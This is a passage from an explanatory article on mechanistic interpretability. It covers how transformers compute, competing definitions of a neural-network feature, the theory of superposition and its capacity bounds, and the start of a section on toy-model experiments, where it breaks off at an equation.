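# Features in neural networks: what they are, how they form, and how models read and connect them

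## What a transformer computes and what researchers mean by a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that bring the network's output closer to the example data. The people who build a network choose how it trains, but they do not write the procedure it learns, and they cannot work out that procedure by reading a list of several billion weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. Its researchers most often use the feature as their unit of analysis. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents internally and can use in later computation. Typical candidates are "this text is in French" and "the subject of this sentence is plural".

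Researchers disagree about exactly what a feature is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts this lack of clarity among the field's most significant open questions. The competing definitions all depend on details of how neural networks compute.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first uses a lookup table to turn each input token into a list of $d$ numbers, called the token's embedding. In small models $d$ is a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. A list of $d$ numbers can be treated as a point in a $d$-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Any list of $d$ numbers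 that the network computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Between the embedding and the output sits a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this stack that most later work uses. Neither part of a layer overwrites the token's list of numbers. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream, and after layer $\ell$ it equals

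$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the attention and MLP parts have added so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for each vocabulary token, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part. For a fixed input, most of that step folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

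The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Space in the stream is scarce. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

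Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains many heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately. A head does two things, and they come apart cleanly. One is choosing where to look. The head multiplies the stream at the current token by one matrix to get a "query", and the stream at the current and every earlier token by another matrix to get "keys". The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the entries pairwise and add up) scores how well the two match, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The other is choosing what to copy. A third matrix, $W_V$, extracts a short vector from each token, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to $d$ numbers:

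$$\text{output at token } t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the stream at token $s$, and $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. The query and key matrices affect only $A$, while the other two affect only what information the head moves between tokens. For example, the sentence opening "The athlete that the managers like" calls for a singular verb next. A head could help by putting most of its weight on "athlete" rather than "managers" and copying "singular" into the stream at "like", where the model has to predict the verb.

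The MLP part works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the stream's $d$ numbers into a longer list. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry of that list by itself. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry after this step is a neuron. So a neuron has a row of $W_1$, which fixes the pattern it responds to, and a column of $W_2$, which is the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to how active it is. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 14,336 neurons in every layer. (Its MLPs include an extra multiplication, but a neuron still responds to a pattern and adds a fixed vector.)

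### Why neurons came first

The obvious way to study a network with thousands of separate detectors is to work out what each one detects. Sharkey and colleagues trace this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the single neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. The approach worked well for a while, mostly in networks that process images.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They ran seven checks. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle, and artificial curves also activated it. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually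 stopped responding and the next one in the family started. The other three checks used the weights. The weights leading into the neuron implemented a sensible way to detect a curve, later neurons used its output to detect circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. They pointed out that these checks don't rule out the neuron responding to something else in rare cases, but the standard of evidence is high, and few features since have met all of it.

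The same work introduced the idea of a circuit, a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects a simple early curve detector to a more refined later one. The large positive weights in that grid themselves lie along a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the later one through negative weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, broadens the definition so that a circuit's nodes can be features or whole attention and MLP layers, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

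Some neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. According to Olah and colleagues, a link between two neurons with five meanings each is really 25 links that nobody can examine one at a time. Sharkey and colleagues say that attention heads are polysemantic too.

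Olah and colleagues also observed this mixing directly. One layer of InceptionV1 has a detector that responds specifically to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, though Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

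### Spaces with meaningful axes and spaces without

In the MLP, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ gives us a reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons has the values (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). ReLU therefore treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, which puts some pressure on training to align features with those axes. A space whose axes are special in this way has a privileged basis.

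The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Parts of the network multiply it by matrices and add to it. One can therefore rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in every matrix that takes input from it, and apply the rotation in every matrix that adds to it. The model's outputs stay the same, but the 17th coordinate now represents something else. On this argument, it makes little sense to ask what the 17th coordinate represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis for this reason. They add that a privileged basis makes it possible for features to align with its axes, but that features often don't.

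The argument about the stream is mathematically correct but slightly wrong about trained models. In practice, a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They trained a variant with fixed random rotations between the stream and every layer. It learned just as well, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream, so the model evidently doesn't need them. They provisionally suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its corrections one coordinate at a time. Extreme coordinates can still have a function, however. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*,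 traced those in the last layer to a tendency to predict common words.

For some years, researchers who compared neurons with other units may have measured the wrong values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after $W_2$, where the axes have no special status. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement and asked how many units they had to keep, with all others held at their average values, to preserve the model's preference for the right verb form. Using neurons, before $W_2$, instead of MLP outputs made the circuit about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons, around 200 were enough for near-perfect results. That matched the units of sparse autoencoders, which are trained separately and which many researchers had adopted because neurons seemed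 unworkable.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts in the same model. After "an", one group of six neurons in six layers raises the probability of words that start with a vowel. Removing these six drastically changed the model's predictions on most of 8,000 prompts ending in "an". When the researchers instead kept only those six and four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the predictions stayed nearly the same.

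This is good evidence that neurons are worth re-examining, but it only weakly supports the old doctrine. Removing any one of the six neurons does almost nothing, so the unit here is the group. The groups explain a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts, and the contribution of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. The search method may account for some of the shortfall, but nobody has yet found a small set of neurons responsible for each of most of the things the model does.

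### Competing definitions of a feature

If features aren't simply neurons, the word needs another definition. The loosest is in the glossary of *Zoom In*, which defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any single number that could be computed from it. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition in the toy-models paper and found it too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, but the definition counts all three as features. They also considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, but that excludes too much. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed.

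Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. Curves qualify, because neurons that detect them appear in one vision network after another. If a property currently appears only in polysemantic neurons, calling it a feature means predicting that a larger network would give it its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to use, because no one studying a particular model can train the enormous one needed to test that prediction.

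Theoretical papers avoid the problem by assuming features exist. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list of numbers, and every entry is defined as a feature. An entry is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The experimenters therefore know the true features and can compare them with what the network stored. These experiments don't test whether real text is made up of features like these.

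Under the most demanding definition, features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the quantities it works with. Finding them is like decompiling a program to recover the variables in its source code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold a version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they describe features as variables of the model's computation that researchers must posit and then discover, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. However, a network may have no single clean algorithm to recover. The convincing cases come from small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, and even there researchers have revised their account of the same MLP layer more than once.

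In day-to-day work, most people use "feature" more modestly, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that one can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues formalize this usage. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and a feature for that concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure may be a direction, a curved surface or another shape.

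A feature must track a property of the input, and later layers must use it, because either can happen without the other. A simple classifier trained on activations may predict a property very well even though no later layer uses that information. Pushing an activation in some direction may also change what the model writes even though that direction doesn't track anything in ordinary inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from Harding, further require that the representation can be wrong. For example, if researchers transplant the "red" part of one activation into the activation for a blue object, the model should become more likely to treat the object as red.

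A feature that passes such tests may not be the only one for its concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may remain undiscovered.

Most work assumes that each feature is represented by a direction, and that an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It covers only the step from features to activations, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Whether it holds for a given layer therefore depends on what one counts as a feature.

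### One layer described with two, four or twenty features

Suppose a network has to say whether an image shows a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube, and a researcher has twenty images to study it with. At some layer the activation is

$$h = r\,u + c\,v + \text{a small remainder}$$

where $r$ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, $c$ is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, and $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions of length one. The remainder holds minor clues, such as whether the surface looks furry or slightly translucent.

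The natural description has two features, colour and shape, with directions $u$ and $v$. Both are active on every image. We could also list four features, one per kind of object: $u+v$ for a red cube, $u-v$ for a red egg, $-u+v$ for a blue cube and $-u-v$ for a blue egg. Exactly one of these is active on each image. Apart from the remainder, the two descriptions give the same numbers. We could even list twenty features, one per image, each pointing in the direction of that image's activation. This list reproduces all twenty activations exactly, including the remainder. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active features, so a larger one could plausibly move from the two-feature description towards the four-feature one, and then the twenty-feature one.

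The two-feature description is the best one for predicting new cases. Even if none of the twenty images contained a red cube, we could use it to predict the activation a red cube should produce. It also gives the simplest edit. Subtracting $2u$ from the activation of any red object should make the network label it blue.

Four features are useful for testing the network. A software tester divides possible inputs into classes that the program should handle alike, then checks each class. If the network behaves consistently within each of the four kinds of object, the tester can examine four cases instead of every possible image, and can easily see if only blue eggs cause errors, for example.

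The list of twenty is just memorisation and is useless for a twenty-first image, but it allows a complete check of behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. A list is also the right description where the network itself has memorised. No rule can derive celebrities' birthdays from their names, so an account of how a model recalls them can't be much shorter than a list of the names and birthdays.

Which description fits the network's computation depends on how the next layer uses $h$. If it uses colour and shape separately, those are the primitives. Suppose instead that it has four neurons, one of which computes $\text{ReLU}(h\cdot(u+v) - 1)$. Ignoring the remainder, the dot product is 2 for a red cube, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a blue egg, so this neuron is active only for red cubes. Each of the other three neurons is active for only one of the other objects. Colour and shape are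 then the components of $h$, and the four objects are features in their own right one layer later.

The definitions classify these candidates differently. Under the one in Barez and colleagues' survey, "red" and "red cube" both count as features, since both are reusable and can pass the predictive and causal tests. A feature for a single image doesn't count, because it can't recur in other images. A sufficiently large network might well give neurons to both "red" and "red cube", so the definition based on such a network doesn't decide between them either. Only the requirement that features be computational primitives selects one of the two, and it can do so here because the example specifies the weights.

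Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network always depends partly on what the explanation is for, and that crude steering needs less precision than a guarantee about behaviour. The example supports this, since we can't say how many features this layer has until we know what the description is for. But a description can be wrong whatever its purpose. One that made furriness the main feature of this layer would mispredict most of the network's answers.

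## Theory: how many features a layer can hold and still use

A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more than $d$ features in superposition, reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much error this causes, at least for features that fit the theory's assumptions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

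Written as an equation, the linear representation hypothesis is

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\,\varphi_i$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength in the activation $h$. The number of features, $m$, can be much larger than $d$. On any one input, nearly all the $\alpha_i$ are zero.

The equation may describe all of a model or only part of it. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence that a network has no other kind.

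The strong version can be refuted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is much harder to test, because a failure for one feature isn't evidence about any other, and each new model has to be tested again. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. They also found that many papers assume the hypothesis to justify their tools.

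"Represented as a direction" can itself mean several things. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" might all differ by the same vector. A linear readout might measure the concept, or adding a vector might change it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved how these are connected in a model's last layer. There each word $y$ has a vector $\gamma_y$, and its score is $h\cdot\gamma_y$. Suppose that $\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}}$, $\gamma_{\text{woman}}-\gamma_{\text{man}}$ and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$. The softmax then gives

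$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot(\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}}) = a\,(h\cdot\bar\gamma),\qquad a>0$$

so a linear readout along $\bar\gamma$ measures the concept. Changing it takes a second vector, $\bar\lambda$. This one must have a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma$ and a zero dot product with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently, such as English versus French. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $h$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds between "king" and the French "roi" alone.

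The vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it needn't point the same way. Training doesn't fix the angles between directions either. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $h$ by the inverse transpose of $A$, the angles change but all the output probabilities stay the same. To resolve this, Park and colleagues use the covariance of the word vectors to compute angles, so that independent concepts come out perpendicular. The measuring and changing vectors then coincide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats this kind of freedom as the central issue and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same.

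Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* is a rebuttal to both papers. Its central objection is that the perpendicular directions they report appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs hold only for the last layer, where the activation feeds straight into the softmax. For the middle layers, which most interpretability work examines, the equation above is an assumption.

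### Superposition and interference

To read feature $i$ linearly, we take the dot product of $h$ with some reading vector $v_i$:

$$v_i\cdot h = (v_i\cdot\varphi_i)\,\alpha_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot\varphi_j)\,\alpha_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define superposition. A set of features is in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and some decoder can still recover them all. A feature counts as recovered if $R^2$, the share of its variance that the decoder accounts for, is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this threshold, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

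Having polysemantic neurons isn't enough to meet this definition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two neurons and two features, where the features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions don't overlap.

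They also show how much the decoder matters by storing two features in one dimension. One has direction $+1$ and the other $-1$, so $h=\alpha_1-\alpha_2$. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and off (0) otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are on and cancel out. At $p = 1\%$, this decoder reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The best linear decoder reaches 0.5 however rare the features are, because half the variance of $h$ always comes from the other feature.

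The reading vector $v_i$ doesn't have to equal $\varphi_i$, and interference depends on how $v_i$ overlaps with the other features' directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has the nearby direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Reading "cat" with $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but this reading vector is longer than $(1, 0)$, so it amplifies any noise. Once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of reading vectors removes all the interference.

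### A million features in a thousand dimensions

Take a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a dictionary of a million features, each with a random direction of length one. On some input, 20 features are active with strength 1. We check for a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's activation vector $h$ with the feature's direction, and we count the feature as present if the result exceeds 0.5.

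The dot product of two random directions has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The reading for an absent feature is the sum of 20 such dot products, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{20/1000}\approx 0.14$. The threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations away, and a normally distributed reading gets that high about once in 5,000 times. A million absent features therefore produce roughly 200 false readings. The 20 real features nearly always pass the threshold, but the next layer would have to find them among about 220 candidates.

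*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested this kind of normal approximation on random dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, with 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted failure rate was close to the observed rate when failures were rare.

Much of the error comes from the choice of threshold. Raising it to 0.7 reduces the expected number of false readings to about 0.4 per input, while the number of real features missed rises only to about 0.3. This works because every active feature has strength 1. A feature with strength 0.6 would usually go undetected.

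**Sparsity** has the largest effect. If we go back to the 0.5 threshold and halve the number of active features to 10, the false readings fall from 200 to 0.3. If we double it to 40, they rise to about 6,200. The size of the dictionary matters much less. A dictionary ten times as large produces ten times as many false readings, but about 35% more dimensions would cancel that out. Vompa's theorem has the same pattern. Without noise, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

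$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of active features. For our example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1\%$, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions.

That guarantee covers typical inputs, but a layer that must handle every possible combination of $k$ active features needs many more dimensions. In the example, suppose the 20 active features are the ones that overlap most with some absent feature. Each overlap is only about 0.14, but together they produce a reading of about 2.7, far above the normal reading for a feature that is present. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder that works for all combinations needs a width that grows nearly as fast as $k^2$, and that a width of about $k^2\log m$ is enough. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, as long as few are active together.

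Arranging a million directions in 1,000 dimensions carefully, instead of at random, barely reduces their average squared overlap. Random directions average 0.001, and no arrangement can average less than 0.000999, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. So if all features are equally likely to appear together, even a perfect arrangement reduces the variance of the interference by only a tenth of a percent. A better arrangement can reduce the largest overlaps by more, since the worst pair among a million random directions overlaps by roughly 0.22.

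When some features appear together more often than others, a layer can arrange their directions to limit the harm from overlap. Features that never appear together can overlap harmlessly. Features that often appear together can support each other, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. In the simplest case, two features are always present to the same degree, and both have the direction $1/\sqrt2$ in a single dimension. Reading either one gives half of its own strength plus half of the other's, which is correct because the two strengths are equal. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly if the rank of the features' covariance matrix is no higher than the layer's width. Their example from text is "December", whose presence is evidence for "Christmas". The same arrangement would mislead a model when a text is about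 Christmas in July.

**Non-linear decoding** can remove interference that a single dot product can't. One method is to find the feature with the highest reading, subtract its contribution from $h$, and read all the features again. In our example, the highest of the million false readings is typically about 0.7 and the highest true one about 1.25, so the first pick is almost certainly right. Subtracting it reduces the interference for the other features, and repeating the process can find all 20. For suitably chosen directions, more elaborate methods recover every combination of $k$ active features exactly with a width of a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. In our example, $k\ln(m/k) = 20\ln(50{,}000)$, or about 216.

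Garg and colleagues show that a linear readout with a bias and an activation function, which is what a single neuron computes, doesn't achieve most of this gain. With two features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder worked where a linear one couldn't, but it fails when both features are on, and Garg and colleagues allow no such exceptions. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the repeated kind of decoding, so they could in principle pack features more densely than a one-step encoder, such as a standard sparse autoencoder's, can read.

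Whether these features count as linearly decodable depends on the definition. For a million independent features of equal variance, a bound in Shi and colleagues implies that the best purely linear decoder has an average $R^2$ of at most $d/m$, or 0.001, because slight interference on all the absent features adds up. A decoder that outputs 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.7, has an $R^2$ of about 0.97. These features are therefore in non-linear superposition by the definition of Prieto and colleagues. Garg and colleagues would count the same readings as linear access, as would Vompa, because both only require each reading to be within a fixed distance of the true value.

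### From storing features to computing with them

A layer also has to combine features into new ones, and this takes more resources than storing them. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the standard test problem, Universal AND. A network receives $m$ features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once, and has to compute for every pair whether both are on.

The obvious way to detect every pair of active features is to use one neuron per pair. $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which pairs share neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. To find out whether a text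 is both French and a question, we average all the neurons connected to both "French" and "question". If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only "French" is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless another feature in its subset is also on. When few features are active, this happens in only a few of the averaged neurons.

With this method, the number of neurons needed for an error below $\varepsilon$ grows only as a power of $\log m$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The formula is less impressive at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues work out that the power in question, $\log_2^8 m$, is already about 25 billion for a million features, which have 500 billion pairs. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer must first separate them, and the theorem requires about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives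 $m^{2/3}$, which matches its result for deeper circuits.)

Hänni and colleagues also found that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. So even if a classifier can detect "French question" in a model's activations, the model may never have learned the combination.

Errors also build up when such layers are chained. Having a threshold that separates the "on" cases from the "off" cases isn't enough, because the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues give an example where two features are separable in this sense but no MLP layer can make their AND separable. Features can be combined repeatedly if every reading stays within a small $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 and extra layers correct the errors in between. Hänni and colleagues describe deep networks of width $d$ that imitate circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$ on all but a negligible fraction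 of inputs, though Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, set a harder task and proved the first lower bounds on the size of network it requires. Their inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the same architecture must be able to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs when its weights are set appropriately. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits, which the weights must hold. A network with a fixed number of layers, $n$ neurons in each and a fixed number of bits per weight has about $n^2$ bits. So it needs at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, and $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Allowing errors on some inputs doesn't change these bounds much. But $n$ dimensions can represent far more features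 than $n$ neurons can compute, a number exponential in $n$.

To put rough numbers on this, 100 million weights with 2 usable bits each could specify a list of about 9 million ANDs.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound. It needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and makes no errors, so its layers can be chained. However, the basic version allows only a small fixed number of active inputs. With $v$ active inputs, the number of neurons needed rises by a factor of about $v2^v\log m$. For the 20 active features in our earlier example, $v2^v$ is about 21 million, so the lower bound is more informative than the construction.

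Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that can be set to perform any task in a large family. Universal AND can exceed it because "all pairs" is one fixed task with a very short description. A network with $\sqrt m$ neurons can therefore compute about $m^2/2$ outputs, far more features than the limit would permit. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit doesn't constrain any single function, and a trained model computes a single function. Still, the combinations that matter in language, such as which first names and surnames belong to the same famous person, look more like an arbitrary list than a simple rule. For that sort of knowledge, the number of weights is probably a better guide to capacity than the number of directions that fit into the layer.

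### When the directions can be recovered

So far, the decoder has been given every $\varphi_i$, but a researcher studying a trained model has only the activations and has to infer the directions from them. A dictionary is identifiable if only one set of directions fits the data, up to order and scale.

Without further assumptions, activations never determine a unique set of feature directions. We can mix the directions with any invertible transformation, apply its inverse to the strengths, and get exactly the same activations. Sparsity can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose there are four features in three dimensions and exactly two are active on each input, with varying strengths. Each pair of features spans a plane, so the activations lie on six planes. Three of these planes meet along each true direction, while only two meet along any other line. With enough clean data, we could therefore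 find the four directions without knowing anything else about them.

Some activations are still ambiguous. If an activation lies where the plane of features 1 and 2 crosses the plane of features 3 and 4, either pair describes it equally sparsely. In general, if two different sets of $k$ active features can produce the same activation, then some combination of at most $2k$ directions adds up to zero. Such combinations are unavoidable once $2k$ exceeds $d$, and combinations that nearly add up to zero become more common as directions get closer together. When two directions almost coincide, the planes through them do too, and a little noise hides the difference. Shi and colleagues mention a more extreme case, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If all three features are equally active, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from an input where all are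 absent.

The data can also limit which features are recoverable. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, only their sum can be identified. The sparsest description also isn't always the intended one. In the layer with coloured eggs and cubes, using one feature for each of the four combinations of colour and shape is sparser than using separate colour and shape features, because only one feature is active at a time instead of two. Shi and colleagues report that the best solution for a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.

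Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves a more encouraging result, but for a different kind of access. The object of study is a function

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$$

in which each $v_i$ is a direction and $\sigma_i$ is an unknown response to it. There can be more directions than dimensions. The researcher can choose any $x$ and observe $f(x)$ with a small error. Liu assumes that no response changes faster than some fixed rate and that no two directions are closer than some minimum angle. Under these conditions, an algorithm recovers $f$ on a bounded region, along with every direction whose response is noticeably non-linear there. The time and number of queries it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

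Recovering the directions $v_i$ requires non-linear responses. If all the responses were linear, $f$ would depend only on a single weighted sum of the $v_i$, and infinitely many sets of directions have the same sum. Non-linear responses can be told apart by their frequencies. Each $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$ varies only along $v_i$, so the waves that make it up all run in that direction. In frequency space, $f$ therefore lies on $n$ lines that meet only at the origin. The algorithm measures how much of $f$ lies in each region of this space, discards regions that contain little, and divides the rest until it has located the lines.

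Liu takes this as a reason for optimism about superposition, and it does show that overlap alone doesn't make features unrecoverable. But the recovered directions $v_i$ are those a function responds to. Each output of a plain MLP layer is already a sum of this form, with one term per neuron, so the $v_i$ would be the neurons' input weights, which anyone with the model can look up. A stack of layers isn't generally such a sum. The theorem also requires being able to choose the inputs. Liu notes strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in general from given samples alone.

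### What the theorems take for granted

Every result in this section assumes the features exist, and none shows that training a transformer on text produces activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions. Finding a list of features that fits the activations well doesn't prove it either, because a list with one feature per input, like the one for the twenty images, always fits.

Applying the bounds to a real layer also requires numbers that nobody can observe directly, such as how many features are active. In the worked example, going from 20 to 40 active features multiplied the false readings by thirty. That calculation also assumed that the features had equal strengths and random directions. Sparse autoencoders can be used to estimate how many features are active, but their designers choose how sparse to make them, so the estimate partly reflects that choice.

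Mathematicians set the weights by hand in the constructions for computing in superposition. These constructions prove that efficient solutions exist, but gradient descent may find others. Even a correct count of features might leave out some of a model's knowledge. Smith, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess network, for example, might move its knights correctly by using many small heuristics, without a feature for how knights move. A limit on the number of directions in a layer wouldn't measure how much of this kind of knowledge the layer can hold.

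## Experiments on small networks given known features

To see which arrangements gradient descent finds, researchers have trained networks small enough to inspect completely, on data whose features they defined themselves.

### From dropping features to overlapping them

Elhage and colleagues ran the founding experiment for their toy-models paper in 2022. Their network squeezes a list $x$ of $m$ numbers through a layer with only $d$ dimensions, and then tries to rebuild the list:

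$$h = Wx,\qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

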